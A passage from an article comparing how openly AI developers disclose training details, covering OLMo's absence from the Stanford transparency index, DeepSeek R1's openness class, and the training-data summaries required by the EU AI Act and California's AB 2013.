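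*Just How Open Is "Open-Source" AI?*, from the newsletter Why Try AI, puts R1 in Class III, the lowest class of the Model Openness Framework. Even that may be too generous, because Class III requires a data card and the European reviewers found no datasheet. R1 can't reach Class II unless DeepSeek releases its training code. Class III, or no class at all, poorly describes a release that other developers learned so much from, because the framework measures how complete a release is, while a builder may need only the one part that nobody else has published.

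### Why OLMo is missing from the Stanford index

The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, releases the data, training code and weights of its OLMo language models. With OLMo 3 it also published full details of how it trained the model to reason and the post-training dataset it used. Artificial Analysis gives OLMo 3 all three points for data access, technical disclosure and code. It loses only two of the 18 points, because its data license requires users to credit the source.

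OLMo isn't in the 2025 Stanford index because Wan and colleagues exclude non-profit and academic developers, whose practices "naturally differ from profit-seeking companies". The rule is reasonable for a ranking meant to put pressure on companies, since a non-profit has less to lose by publishing its methods. The team says it also applied the rule in earlier editions, but open collaborations such as those behind BLOOMZ and StarCoder were included through the companies that led them.

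The rule excludes most of the developers that disclose the most about training. In December 2026, the top 14 entries on Artificial Analysis's leaderboard all came from three research organizations: the Allen Institute, the Swiss AI Initiative and the Institute of Foundation Models. The 15th was a model from Nvidia, which declined to take part in Stanford's 2025 edition, so the Stanford index covers none of the developers in the top 15.

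The developers of OLMo and BLOOMZ disclosed more than IBM, which has a perfect upstream score, by releasing the training data itself. BLOOMZ was still third on the European list in 2026. Without such a reference point, IBM's score would look like the limit of what a developer can disclose.

Readers also can't see how much training knowledge is already public. When a company keeps its data filters or training settings secret, a builder planning a model of modest size may find a complete alternative in OLMo's files. Open alternatives also exist for larger models, such as the Swiss AI Initiative's Apertus, which has 70 billion parameters, nearly nine times as many as the Granite model that Stanford scored. Public knowledge is a much weaker substitute for what companies keep secret about the largest commercial models, because none of these open projects has trained at that scale.

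If Stanford scored OLMo, OLMo might not beat IBM, because open projects can lose points for not stating figures that anyone with the data could work out, as they did in Islam and Zaman's audit. The Stanford team could avoid an awkward ranking by publishing OLMo's results as an unranked reference. Readers would then see what a fully open developer discloses and which questions it fails for reasons unrelated to secrecy.

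### What the law requires developers to publish

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU to publish a summary of their training data. According to Wan and colleagues, penalties for breaking the Act's rules on these models could apply from 2 August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the requirement took effect. That deadline covers every flagship model in the 2025 index, because the companies and the index team chose them as of May 2025.

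Since 1 January 2026, a California law, AB 2013, has required developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post a high-level summary of their training datasets. The table compares both laws with the Stanford indicators.

| Topic | EU template | California's AB 2013 | Stanford index, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | Large public datasets by name; the largest web domains | Sources or owners of the datasets | Up to five sources of each kind |
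| Amount | Broad bands | Number of data points, in general ranges | One significant figure |
| Processing | Steps to respect copyright and remove illegal content | Whether the developer cleaned or changed the data, and why | All methods, their purposes and how the company carried them out |
| Synthetic data | Models that generated it | Whether the developer used it | Up to five sources and their purposes |
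| Copyright and personal information | Measures to respect copyright opt-outs | Whether the data include either | No general question |

Wan and colleagues aligned their indicators with the categories in the EU template, and they expect scores to rise in the 2026 edition because companies must publish a summary. A thorough summary could earn points for acquisition methods, public datasets, crawling, customers' data and synthetic data sources. Of these, only public datasets and synthetic data sources would mainly help someone building a model. A company could therefore gain several points by obeying the law while keeping its training methods as secret as before.

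A builder may learn little from the data-size bands in the EU template. For text, the bands are below 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and above 10 trillion. IBM's 12 trillion tokens, DeepSeek's 14.8 trillion and Meta's 22 trillion all fall in the top band. The middle band spans a range of 10,000 to one, which is too wide to be useful for planning a training run. Reporting either the middle or the top band would not earn the Stanford point for data size.

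The EU summary could be more useful than the Stanford index on crawled data. Large developers must list the top 10% of the domains they crawled, ranked by how much content they took from each, while the Stanford point for crawling requires no such list. A builder could use the list to see which sites supplied most of a competitor's web text. But it wouldn't show which pages the developer kept after filtering or how often it trained on them, and it could leave out small but valuable sites.

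California's summaries may be even less useful to a builder, because a developer can answer several questions with a yes or no. The law does cover topics that matter to the public, including copyright and personal information.

DeepSeek has already stated that it uses public information from the internet and proprietary datasets from third parties. A statement this general might satisfy a lenient reading of such laws. In its technical papers, DeepSeek adds that it trained the base model on web pages and e-books and did not deliberately include synthetic data. Stanford CRFM quotes these passages but gives no point even for data acquisition methods, although Meta earned that point with similarly broad categories. An author may learn from DeepSeek's answer that the data included e-books, and could then ask which ones, but an engineer learns almost nothing from it.
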